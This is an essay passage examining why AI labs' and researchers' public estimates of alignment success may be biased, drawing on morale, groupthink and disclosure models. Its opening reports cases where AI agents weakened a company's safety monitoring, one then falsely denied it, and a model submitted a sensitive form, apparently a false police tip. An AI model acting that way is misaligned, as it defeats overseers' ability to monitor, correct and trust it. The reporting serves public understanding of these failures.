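On 20 October OpenAI described two newer cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign", the result of an agent being too persistent, but added that it had no satisfying explanation. In OpenAI's defence, it disclosed the cases and admitted what it didn't know. Its wording is better than Anthropic's in July because it doesn't commit the company to a cause that later evidence might rule out. But by using the word "benign", OpenAI still encourages readers to favour the comfortable explanation, and persistence doesn't obviously account for the false denial.

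The two companies also seem to use different names for similar behaviour. In its September report, Anthropic classified a model's tendency to keep pursuing a task despite possible harm as recklessness, and counted it as misalignment. OpenAI offered excessive persistence as a possible explanation other than misalignment. Differences in how often the companies admit to misalignment would therefore partly reflect what each one calls misalignment.

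Sometimes a company describes an event too generally for readers to judge it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts further misbehaviour into four categories and reports "minimal real-world impact". In one category, Claude submitted "a sensitive form on a real website" when it should not have. Anthropic withheld details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems and because the organizations had asked it to. Later that month, ABC News reported that, according to Philadelphia police, an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July. If that was the sensitive form, few readers could have guessed it from Anthropic's description.

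## Morale and the wish to believe

Hope can change what an organization's researchers believe, and outsiders find this harder to detect than changes lawyers or press officers make to its public statements. The researchers may not notice it themselves. Yet few people will spend years on a problem they consider hopeless, so an organization has legitimate reasons to keep its staff hopeful.

### Can hope justify itself?

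One argument treats optimism as a tool:

1. People work harder on a problem when they expect to solve it.
2. Harder work makes success more likely.
3. The stakes are so high that even a small increase is worth a great deal.
4. So people who work on alignment should believe, and say, that it will probably succeed.

The first premise is plausibly true of many people, though some work hardest when frightened. The second holds if the extra work goes into something useful. Few people who think AI could kill everyone would dispute the third. Together, the premises support working hard and keeping spirits up, but not any particular estimate.

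Suppose a dispirited team has a 5% chance of solving alignment and a hopeful one has 8%. If failure would kill all eight billion people alive, the extra three percentage points would save 240 million lives in expectation, which justifies a lot of hard work. But the 8% already includes the effect of hope, so a hopeful team that announces 50% overstates its chances by 42 points.

A defender of optimism could reply that hope only works if the team really believes in the 50%. Suppose the true chance rises steadily with the team's belief *b*, from 5% at no confidence to 8% when the team believes 50%:

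true chance = 0.05 + 0.06 × *b*.

A belief that matches the truth has to satisfy *b* = 0.05 + 0.06 × *b*, which gives *b* = 0.05 / 0.94, or about 5.3%. The honest team would gain only 0.3 of the three points. If morale works like this, honesty lowers the team's chance of success, and someone who cared only about that chance might prefer the delusion.

But other people also make decisions based on the estimate. Suppose a government could prepare a fallback, such as a way to halt AI development, that would avert disaster in one in ten of the cases where the team fails. It would pay for the fallback only if the team's chances looked poor.

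| | Team succeeds | Fallback saves the day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispirited team, states 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Hopeful team, states 8% | 8% | 9.2% | 17.2% |
| Hopeful team, announces 50%, no fallback | 8% | 0% | 8% |

In this invented case, even the dispirited team does more good than the team that announces 50%. Inside the team, too, researchers who believe 50% have less reason to abandon a failing method. There is therefore a much better case for encouraging colleagues than for giving the public a high number. In practice it is hard to do one without the other, because colleagues and possible recruits read what the organization tells the public.

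### Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tried to find a source of motivation that doesn't depend on good odds. In a post published on 1 April 2022, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", he wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. Doubling a near-zero chance of success leaves it near zero, so people who need to see the chance rise will lose heart. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die "with slightly more dignity".

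Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival, so every doubling of the odds adds the same amount of dignity, however low the odds start. Raising the chance of survival from 5% to 8% counts as about 0.7 of a doubling. A researcher who measures progress this way can see that a project helped even if survival remains very unlikely.

Yudkowsky also rejected the argument that people may as well assume their plan will work, because everyone dies if it doesn't. He replied that people who do this rarely stop at one comfortable assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. He was equally opposed to lying to keep people calm or attract resources. He argued that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they can no longer coordinate when a real opportunity appears.

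Still, the post gives some support to the premise that people work harder when the odds are better. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when he put the chance of survival at around 50%, because extra effort makes the most difference at those odds, and that he was now trying a little less hard. He presented this as a sensible response to the odds rather than a loss of morale, but it has a similar effect on how much work gets done.

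The post was dated April Fools' Day, which made it hard to interpret. At the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is a joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, and finally tells the questioner to decide by working out what is true. Just before this, he wrote that one should offer people who might panic "an easy line of retreat", so he seems to have made the message ambiguous on purpose, for readers who couldn't bear it.

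Some readers were confused, so Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in a comment that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, endorsed the comment. Bensinger added that MIRI didn't require its researchers to share this view, and that not all of them did. In his 2021 survey, the five respondents from MIRI had put the chance of a drastically worse future from misaligned AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Three of the five had left about a 30% chance of avoiding that outcome, so treating the post as MIRI's collective estimate would misrepresent most of them.

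### What despair costs

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes the trap that Yudkowsky wanted people to avoid. People who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing, even though some actions would still help more than others. They might give up alignment research and sink into depression, or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures.

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky's own framing pushed people into the same trap. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, called it "demotivating and depressing" and noted that "die with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He proposed borrowing an attitude from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing works out which cards could still save the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will turn up. Ladish thought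 this strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's, and that people can hope while accepting terrible odds. In the comments, he mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish was confident that the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

Other commenters worried that Ladish's alternative would bring back wishful thinking. A card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive, so people could mistake a bad plan for an out, or act recklessly because they thought it was the only out left. Ladish accepted the risk but thought too few people were trying to come up with good plans at all.

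Despair doesn't discourage everyone. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they now saw that the experts had no solution. Another said it had brought them to tears. We can't tell from a handful of comments whether the post drew more researchers into the field than it drove away.

If Ladish is right about morale, saying that failure is nearly certain works against anyone who wants researchers to keep working or new ones to join. This makes it more likely that Yudkowsky meant what he said, though no more likely that he was right. Discouraging researchers later became less harmful to his own organization, because MIRI (2024) expected to give policy and communications priority over research.

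### When ignoring bad news spreads

A wish to believe might stay with one person or take over a whole group. The economist Roland Bénabou, in *Groupthink* (2013), built a model of when each happens. Several people work on a joint project, and each person's payoff is

*V* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others].

*V* is the value of the project, and *α* is the share of the payoff that depends on a member's own effort. All members receive the same news about *V*. If it is bad, each member can, consciously or not, accept it and stop working or ignore it and carry on. Those who ignore it may waste their effort, but in the meantime they enjoy looking forward to success.

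How tempting it is to ignore the news depends on what colleagues do. If the project has become harmful, colleagues who carry on make things worse for everyone. That makes the truth more painful and ignoring it more of a relief, so denial spreads. If the project is still worth something, colleagues who carry on do some good. That makes the truth easier to face, so their denial makes other members more realistic. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It doesn't depend on people copying each other or treating a colleague's confidence as evidence, because everyone in the model has seen the same news.

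For example, suppose there is an 80% chance of good news, the project is worth 2 if the news is good, and 80% of each member's payoff depends on the others. The gain from denial is the result a member in denial looks forward to minus the result a realist expects.

| Value of carrying on after bad news | Gain from denial if the others face the truth | Gain from denial if the others ignore it |
|---|---|---|
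| −2 (harmful) | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| +0.5 (still useful) | 2.0 | 1.3 |

In the harmful case, a realist whose colleagues have all stopped expects 0, while someone in denial imagines 2. If the colleagues all carry on, the realist expects 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. A member who joins them in denial expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, because people who always ignore bad news can't fully trust their own optimism. Denial therefore raises the member's expectation by 2.8, from −1.6 to 1.2.

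If *q* is the chance of good news, and *H* and *L* are the project's values after good and bad news, a group can settle into either realism or denial when

(1 − *q*) × (*H* − *L*) < (1 − *α*) × (−*L*).

In the harmful case, the left side is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the right side is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Both patterns can therefore last, provided the members' desire for hope is neither very weak nor very strong, and two identical teams could respond to the same bad news in opposite ways. If only 30% of each member's payoff depended on the others, the right side would fall to 0.6 and only one pattern could last. If carrying on is still useful, the right side is negative, so the condition never holds.

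The model also separates good morale from harmful groupthink. Shared optimism can benefit a group if carrying on is useful and members would otherwise do too little. If carrying on is harmful, denial always leaves the group worse off on average. It does damage after bad news and makes good news less believable, since members know they would have felt cheerful whatever the news.

Beliefs tend to spread from managers down to employees, because managers' mistakes hurt employees more than the reverse. Groups in denial also have a motive to silence anyone who brings up bad news. Bénabou therefore recommends protecting dissent in advance, for example through whistleblower laws. Secret non-disparagement agreements like OpenAI's would have discouraged dissent.

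Experiments support the theory better for individuals than for groups. People who learn how they rank on an IQ test adjust their beliefs less after bad news than after good. For groups, Bénabou knew of no formal study and relied on case histories. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it although they could have. He also cites a study which found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. These managers were risking their own money, so they probably believed what they were telling their customers.

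### A research team that shares one fate

An alignment team at an AI company could easily meet the condition for contagious denial. If its method is failing, colleagues who ignore the warning signs may help release a system that harms everyone, so carrying on is worse than stopping. Members also have few ways to escape the harm. A researcher can resign and sell any shares, but would still live in a world with that system.

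In the model, either self-deception or shared realism can last in such a team. This suggests that the team's agreement is weak evidence in either direction, even when every member had access to the full results. By contrast, if a university group's theory of alignment fails, the group mostly loses grant money and time, and someone may still learn from the work. In that case, one member's excessive optimism gives the others no extra reason to share it.

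The pull towards denial is weaker if rivals would build the same system a few months after the company stopped, because carrying on then does little extra harm. If the company is more careful than its rivals, carrying on might even help. Believing that one's rivals are worse would make a job at an AI company much easier to live with, so people who think so have a reason not to examine the belief closely.

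### Accounts from people who left

Shaya Zarkesh describes this temptation in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), published about three months after quitting Anthropic. Zarkesh had joined the company in October 2024 and risen to lead an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people, but argues that staff who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. In Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable.

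Zarkesh argues that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. The more charitably its staff view other companies, the harder it is for them to justify their own acceleration. The incentive is also personal, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh began to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but says "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" became clear only after leaving. Working among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues with the same biases had made those biases harder to see.

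The letter is good evidence that motivated reasoning can affect thoughtful people at an alignment organization. The beliefs it describes as distorted are about whether Anthropic is good for the world and whether its rivals can be trusted, not about the chance of solving alignment. Leaving can create biases too, because someone who has given up a job has a motive to believe the decision was right. Zarkesh had also spent the three months talking to people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, who have biases of their own. But Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for recent sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run, which a writer who only wanted to justify leaving might have left out.

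Fear and greed, as well as hope, clouded people's judgement. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a "fear-greed complex that paralyzed me at Anthropic three years ago" and says that it has since spread across the San Francisco Bay Area and that people there are hardly thinking at all. Fear and greed could push an estimate of alignment success in opposite directions, so their net effect is hard to guess.

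Another account comes from an effective altruist who quit a job for a two-week work trial at a prominent organization in the movement and was not hired. The organization's leader later shared some of the feedback, in which someone had called the applicant "a bit of a downer". The applicant was surprised, because colleagues elsewhere had found them unusually cheerful, and concluded that effective altruists are strongly biased towards believing that problems are solvable. People in the movement admire ambition, and ambitious people learn to call a problem challenging but never insurmountable. They can also take on projects that are unlikely to succeed, because they will probably find another good job if a project fails.

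This is one person's account of a rejection. The applicant's best guess was that the reasons were cultural, but the would-be manager had complained of slow progress with a technical framework. Still, the applicant acted against their own professional interest. They edited AI safety research for a living but gave the tenth of their income they had pledged to charity to an anti-malaria group, because they thought people were too confident that they could find and carry out measures to reduce the risk from AI. One commenter agreed that the cultural bias was real but would not have called it optimism, because effective altruists are also unusually pessimistic about some things.

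### When pessimism is the popular view

People can also gain approval for pessimism. Yudkowsky's post was popular enough on LessWrong that one commenter said the votes made them feel as if they were "going crazy". Some voters may have been rewarding candour rather than agreeing with the forecast. But a newcomer who wanted to fit in could reasonably have concluded that pessimism was acceptable there, and perhaps admired.

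In a later exchange on the same forum, a reader said that a balanced writer would have added many more caveats to an argument that alignment is easy. The optimist who had made the argument called this a double standard, because people on the forum called themselves pessimists all the time without facing the same demand. The optimist also said that AI safety experts are a self-selected group who lean towards pessimism. Bensinger had made the opposite complaint in 2022, objecting to what he saw as a stricter standard for people who state a high p(doom) than for people who state a low one. The person he was answering denied having asked for a stricter standard.

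Each side thought its own view faced the tougher questioning. Both could be right about different audiences, since a hiring manager can mark down a pessimistic applicant while forum readers ask an optimist for more caveats. So no single correction for social pressure fits everyone's estimates. The pressure probably pulls people towards what their colleagues and regular readers already think, so an estimate that would disappoint those people deserves somewhat more weight than one that would please them.

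Some people may also lean towards pessimism without any social reward. In Bénabou's model, people who hate disappointment more than they enjoy looking forward to success would play down good news to protect themselves, and under the right conditions their pessimism could spread through a group just as denial does. He considers this less common in practice than wishful thinking. It may be more common among alignment researchers than in the general population, because several of the field's early research programmes ended in disappointment, but nobody seems to have tested this.

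## Silence and vague wording

Some people keep their estimate of alignment's chances to themselves even though no lawyer or contract stops them from sharing it. Their reasons are often public-spirited, but each reason tends to hide a particular kind of estimate, so the estimates that are shared can mislead the public even if they are all true.

### Reasons for saying less

A common reason for silence or vague wording in policy work is that advisers worry officials will stop taking them seriously if they mention human extinction. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 LessWrong dialogue between Habryka and OliviaJ, OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, had heard secondhand of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously after they raised existential risk. The subject also takes a long time to explain, so OliviaJ was often tempted to mention it briefly and move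 on to dangers closer to the policy under discussion, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons.

This filters out the most pessimistic estimates, so officials hear a calmer view than their advisers hold. It also makes misuse look like the main danger and alignment like a side issue. OliviaJ thought advisers also failed to strike the right tone. They typically talk about AI's immense potential and risks, and about balancing innovation with safety, so an official would not guess that they think everyone might die.

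Other people stay quiet because they fear starting a race. Anyone who warns a government that AI could soon overpower humanity is also telling it that AI would be a powerful thing to own. OliviaJ tentatively leaned towards approving of silence for this reason. People with this fear mostly withhold forecasts that powerful AI is near, so researchers seem to have more time to solve alignment than the forecasters believe. A company that thought it had nearly solved alignment might also keep quiet, in case rivals took the news as permission to speed up. Fear of a race could therefore bias public estimates of success in either direction.

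The wish to avoid panic has a clearer effect. A researcher who thinks the odds are terrible may soften the message to spare people distress or to avoid frightening the public into demanding hasty laws. Yudkowsky did something like this when he published his "Death With Dignity" post on April Fools' Day, which let frightened readers treat it as a joke. If many pessimists soften their estimates, the public record will look too hopeful.

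People may also withhold a number because giving one would suggest knowledge they don't have, which was Gold's objection to putting figures on extinction. Silence for this reason doesn't skew the published figures towards optimism or pessimism. But the least certain people are probably the most likely to decline, so most published figures will come from confident people, and the field may look more polarized than it is.

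Outsiders can't easily tell this kind of modesty from evasion. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a senator asked Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND think tank, what risk human-level AI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know and called the question very difficult, then listed measures that would help in either case. Habryka considered this answer intentionally evasive, because the senator had already brought up catastrophe, which spared Matheny the awkwardness of introducing it. Another LessWrong user thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Whatever Matheny intended, some listeners probably concluded that the danger wasn't pressing.

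### MIRI's closed research

MIRI kept research secret partly because an idea that helps with alignment might also help someone build dangerous AI. Nate Soares, its executive director, announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

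Soares explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so users know how large a rounding error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish discoveries of that kind. Probability theory alone can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to developing programs that can. MIRI couldn't predict which example its own discoveries would resemble.

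Soares also gave reasons that had little to do with danger. Researchers who expected to publish their ideas tended to avoid any that might turn out to be risky, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and he doubted that outsiders got much from the explanations. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and get useful criticism, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved funding.

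Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) noted that OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's step would be useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. In December 2019, MIRI had described "steady progress" on this research, while admitting disappointment with the concrete results, and asked donors for $1 million to help it keep growing.

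A policy like this hides both successes and failures, and outsiders can't tell which they are missing. In theory, it should make an organization look less successful than it is, because the organization has most reason to hide its most powerful ideas. MIRI warned that its public work didn't represent its research as a whole. Donors gave it more than $6 million in 2020, and any who lacked inside access had to take the main research programme on trust. The policy applied to research results, though, and MIRI's leaders remained open about their pessimism.

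### Leahy and Alfour's charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI start-up Conjecture, thought much of this reticence was dishonest. Their 2023 essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" describes an argument they had heard from AI safety researchers, investors, politicians and others. According to this argument, stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would be great but is infeasible, and anyone who calls for it will lose credibility on feasible measures. The people making the argument therefore thought it better to choose their words tactically, while avoiding outright lies.

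Leahy and Alfour reject the last step. They consider it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention. They thought many people in AI safety were hiding their belief that a saner world would already have stopped AGI progress and that continuing brings a greater than 10% chance of everyone dying.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies such as Anthropic's. They complained that people who privately wanted to stop AGI progress endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced that wish. ARC, the alignment nonprofit that Paul Christiano then ran, had called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour described Christiano's silence as the most conspicuous. Because of such silence, they wrote, people kept telling them that only a minority of the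 field wanted to stop, and companies used this against them.

Leahy and Alfour also argue that reticence is a bad strategy. A view can stay outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider respectable, because the respectable people who hold it won't admit to it. They concede that the first people to speak up will lose influence. They still recommend honesty, even to someone who thinks it will increase the danger, because that person is probably underestimating the harm concealment does. Concealment misleads potential allies, and junior staff copy it from their leaders. If ARC, Open Philanthropy, company safety teams and company leaders all stated the belief publicly, Leahy and Alfour expected this to delay AGI longer than any scaling policy could.

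### Replies to the charge

Several commenters doubted that the hidden belief was as common as the essay claimed. One, who had just written a post about scaling policies, denied ever hiding their views. This commenter often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

Another commenter gave rough estimates of p(doom) to show how someone could sincerely prefer regulation to a pause. They put it at 35% overall, 25% if an executive order paused scaling in 2024, and 5% if a good regulator enforced something like the scaling policies. A strong international halt to all AI-related progress, including hardware, for at least ten years would lower it to 3%. Someone with these estimates could campaign for a regulator without concealing anything, because a simple pause would reduce the risk much less.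 The commenter added that people who campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons aren't lying when they don't mention that world peace would be better.

A third person replied that the word "pragmatic" still suggests that a pause isn't worth aiming for, and that ARC gave no argument for this. The second commenter partly agreed and wrote that ARC should have noted that its conclusion wasn't obvious.

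One commenter who replied had interviewed policy staff while evaluating a grant, and thought many advisers argued for regulation by warning about AI-designed bioweapons even though an AI takeover worried them more. They weren't lying, because they did believe in the bioweapon danger and nobody had asked them about takeover. It would be a lie to understate the takeover risk if someone asked directly. Even so, the commenter was troubled that nearly everyone in a position to give governments a serious warning might choose not to.

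The essay's definition of lying seems too broad. One commenter observed that a person who never mentions taking iron supplements predictably leaves others with a false belief, but isn't deceiving them in any objectionable way. Silence is probably dishonest only if the audience relies on the speaker for that kind of information. People rely on alignment organizations in this way more often than they rely on private individuals.

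Another critic thought Leahy and Alfour had misjudged company leaders, whose public admissions of risk had made campaigning much easier. Campaigners often cited those admissions, and would have had a harder time if the leading companies had been run by people who dismissed the danger as science fiction. A defender of the essay answered that the right comparison was with the same leaders speaking more plainly. Both claims can be true, since the admissions could have helped even if plainer ones would have helped more.

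Habryka and OliviaJ both thought the essay made good points but disliked its accusations. OliviaJ was inclined to accept that an adviser might not mention existential risk in a meeting if explaining it would take too long, but objected to people who speak of "some chance of catastrophe" when they think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. The phrase is literally true, but a listener will probably imagine a much lower probability.

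Habryka suspected that reticence had delayed the public debate. He said that for about five years, people in AI governance had usually been the loudest in asking others not to discuss existential risk in public. In 2023, others ignored them and published open letters and articles, including one by Yudkowsky in *Time*. Habryka thought these were what changed policy, and guessed that the field could have published them at least a year earlier. But he admitted that before ChatGPT people might have laughed at the warnings, in which case the earlier silence did little harm.

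Habryka also accused Conjecture of the same reticence. He said it had pressed LessWrong a few months earlier to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that they would interfere with its private diplomacy. OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had heard a somewhat different account from the company. If Habryka is right, the essay's argument could still be sound, but the episode would show that reticence tempts even people who condemn it in others.

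Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that policy organizations care too much about respectability because they think their problem is persuading people. He thinks most ordinary people and policymakers haven't heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. If so, silence has a larger effect than the arguments about lying suggest, because an official who has never heard of the debate, unlike one who knows it, can't wonder what an adviser is leaving out.

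### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have studied what an audience should conclude when someone with relevant information doesn't share it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) begins with an investor considering a new share offering. The company's officers present audited accounts, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of their technology, and the investor has to ask what they might have left out.

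Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom had each published an answer in 1981. They assumed that sellers can withhold information but can't lie, and that buyers know the sellers have it. Suppose outside auditors have estimated five alignment companies' chances of success at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Readers know the five results but not which company received which. Each company wants to look as promising as possible and can publish its result for free. If all five stay silent, readers will give each the average, 50%. The two companies above 50% will therefore publish, which lowers the average of those still silent.

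| Results still unpublished | What readers assume about a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50% | The 70% and 90% companies |
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 30% | The 50% company |
| 10%, 30% | 20% | The 30% company |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, only the company with the worst result is silent, and readers can work out its result anyway.

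Silence is evidence against whatever an organization wants to show, so the inference reverses for one that benefits from alarm, such as a nonprofit whose donors give more when the danger seems greater. If it commissioned an audit of the risk and never published the result, readers should suspect that the result was reassuring.

An organization may also not know what its audience wants to hear. Saying nothing can then be the safest choice, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains. Alignment organizations often face this problem because investors, donors, recruits and regulators all read the same statements. An estimated 90% chance of success, for example, might please investors but persuade donors that their money isn't needed.

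### Why unravelling often stops

Unravelling can stop partway if publishing also harms a company, such as by revealing research to rivals. Suppose this harm is as bad for the company as losing 25 points in readers' estimates. The 90% and 70% companies still publish. The other three average 30%, so the 50% company would gain only 20 points by publishing and stays silent. Readers then know only that a silent company's result is from 10% to 50%.

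The process also depends on readers being able to check what a company publishes. No auditor can certify the chance that alignment will succeed, so a company can announce 90% whatever it believes. Such an announcement does little to distinguish the company from those with worse prospects, and readers can infer little from a company's silence.

Legal risk can keep a company silent even when it has good news. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) mentions a model in which a drug company says nothing about health risks for fear of lawsuits, which can also keep it from disclosing good news. If lawyers discourage every AI company from stating a probability, readers can infer little from one company's silence.

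Jin and colleagues also cite two subtler reasons for silence. Sellers may avoid collecting information so that nobody can ask them to disclose it. And a company with good news may keep quiet because, if it speaks now, people will notice when it later has nothing to say. For these reasons, it is hard to read the lack of a figure in Leike's hopeful 2026 post as bad news.

Jin and colleagues tested the theory with 422 people in a laboratory. In each pair, a sender saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. A sensible receiver would therefore have treated silence as a sign of the lowest possible number. Instead, receivers guessed too high, and senders profited by hiding low numbers.

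Receivers who never learned the hidden numbers remained too trusting through all 45 rounds. Telling them near the end how often senders had revealed each number didn't make them more sceptical. Receivers became sceptical only when the experimenters told them the true number after every round, and even then slowly. Many players who were naive as receivers were shrewd about withholding bad news as senders.

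Readers of alignment organizations' statements rarely learn what those organizations withheld, so they get little of the feedback that made receivers in the experiment more sceptical. This suggests that the public is more likely to trust silence too much than too little.

### Assuming that hidden work is going well

One form of excessive trust is assuming that work nobody can see is going well. Someone may read about a company's failures to control its models and still suppose that it is dealing with the problem internally. People can make the same assumption about whole areas they don't follow, so worried groups may place their hopes in each other. Alignment researchers who find the science discouraging may count on companies to stop in time, company staff may count on governments to step in, and officials may count on the researchers.

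Trust can also pass from person to person without anyone checking the work. One person who spent years helping to recruit for a secret research programme later admitted that they had lacked even the most basic information about it. They had trusted a colleague, who had trusted Yudkowsky. A newcomer who met several such recruiters might have taken their confidence as independent support for the programme.

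But hidden work isn't always failing. MIRI had decided in advance to keep most results private, good or bad, so readers could infer almost nothing from its silence about a particular result. A reader in that position can do little better than ask how often comparably ambitious research succeeds. Silence is more informative when an organization departs from its usual practice, for instance by leaving one model out of a series of published audit scores.

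Silence is also more informative when the missing information exists and outsiders could check it. For example, Rep. Greg Casar complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had withheld their incident logs. Logs can expose weaknesses in other organizations' systems, which is a legitimate reason not to publish them in full but a weaker reason not to show them privately to an independent reviewer.

### Why the highest claims are the least precise

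A speaker who calls alignment "solvable" says something about the chance of success without revealing an estimate. The disclosure argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that speakers can withhold information but not lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that approach with the one Crawford and Sobel began in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where a speaker can make any claim without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel showed that a biased speaker can still tell the audience which range the truth lies in, but nothing more precise.

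Suppose the speaker knows the true chance of success, *t*, while the reader initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After hearing the speaker, the reader forms an estimate. The reader wants the estimate to equal *t*, but the speaker wants it to equal *t* + *d*, where *d* is the speaker's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the estimate and their own target. If *d* is 0.05, a speaker who knows that the chance is 60% wants the reader to believe it is 65%.

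Exact figures can't reliably tell readers what a biased speaker believes. Suppose a speaker believes the chance of success is 60% but wants readers to believe 65%. If readers took figures literally, the speaker would announce 65%. Readers who knew about the bias would subtract five points, so the speaker would announce 70%, and so on until the figures carried no information. Broad claims can still be informative, because the next claim up may exaggerate by more than the speaker wants.

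Suppose each claim covers a range of chances, and a reader who hears it adopts the midpoint of that range. Let *t* be the border between two neighbouring ranges, with *u* the width of the lower range and *v* the width of the upper one. The two midpoints are *t* − *u*/2 and *t* + *v*/2. A speaker exactly on the border has to be indifferent between the two claims, so the speaker's target must lie halfway between the midpoints:

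*t* + *d* = *t* + (*v* − *u*)/4,

which gives

*v* = *u* + 4*d*.

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives an equivalent rule. With a bias of 0.05, each range must be 0.2 wider than the one below it. If there are three ranges and the lowest has width *w*, then

*w* + (*w* + 0.2) + (*w* + 0.4) = 1,

so *w* is about 0.13. The ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. A fourth range is impossible, because the lowest would need a negative width.

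For example, a speaker who knows that the chance is 40% wants the reader to believe it is 45%. The middle claim would lead the reader to believe 30%, and the highest claim 73%. The speaker makes the middle claim, which is true, because 30% is closer to 45% than 73% is.

The highest claim covers more than half the scale, so a reader learns from it only that the chance is about even or better. The lowest claim narrows the chance to a range of 13 points. For a speaker who wants to sound gloomier than the truth, the ranges are reversed, and the most pessimistic claim covers everything from 0 to 53%.

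A small bias destroys a surprising amount of information. The typical error below is the square root of the reader's average squared error.

| Speaker's bias | Most ranges possible | Highest range | Reader's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 74–100% | 6 points |
| 5 points | 3 | 47–100% | 13 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 30–100% | 18 points |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100% | 29 points |

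With a bias of 25 points or more, the reader learns nothing from the speaker. At every level of bias, the reader's estimates are still correct on average, because the reader allows for the speaker's motives. But the reader loses detail, which hurts the speaker as well. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the outcome with the most ranges if they had to choose before the speaker learned the truth.

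The model assumes that the reader knows exactly how biased the speaker is and in which direction, which no reader of an AI company's blog does. It also assumes that the speaker knows the true chance, speaks only once and loses nothing by lying. Alignment researchers don't know the true chance, and they have consciences and reputations to protect. When speakers have something to lose by lying, they can convey more than the model allows, so Leike's audience may well have learned more from his 85% than that he thought the odds were better than even.

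Real audiences may also understand vague claims less well than the model's reader. In the model, the words are arbitrary. Speakers could use the names of football teams, as Dean points out, provided everyone knew which range each name stood for. People who discuss alignment haven't agreed which ranges "solvable" and "on track" stand for. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment in which some senders with middling news chose vague messages, and receivers failed to draw the right conclusions from them.

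## Whether private estimates differ from public ones

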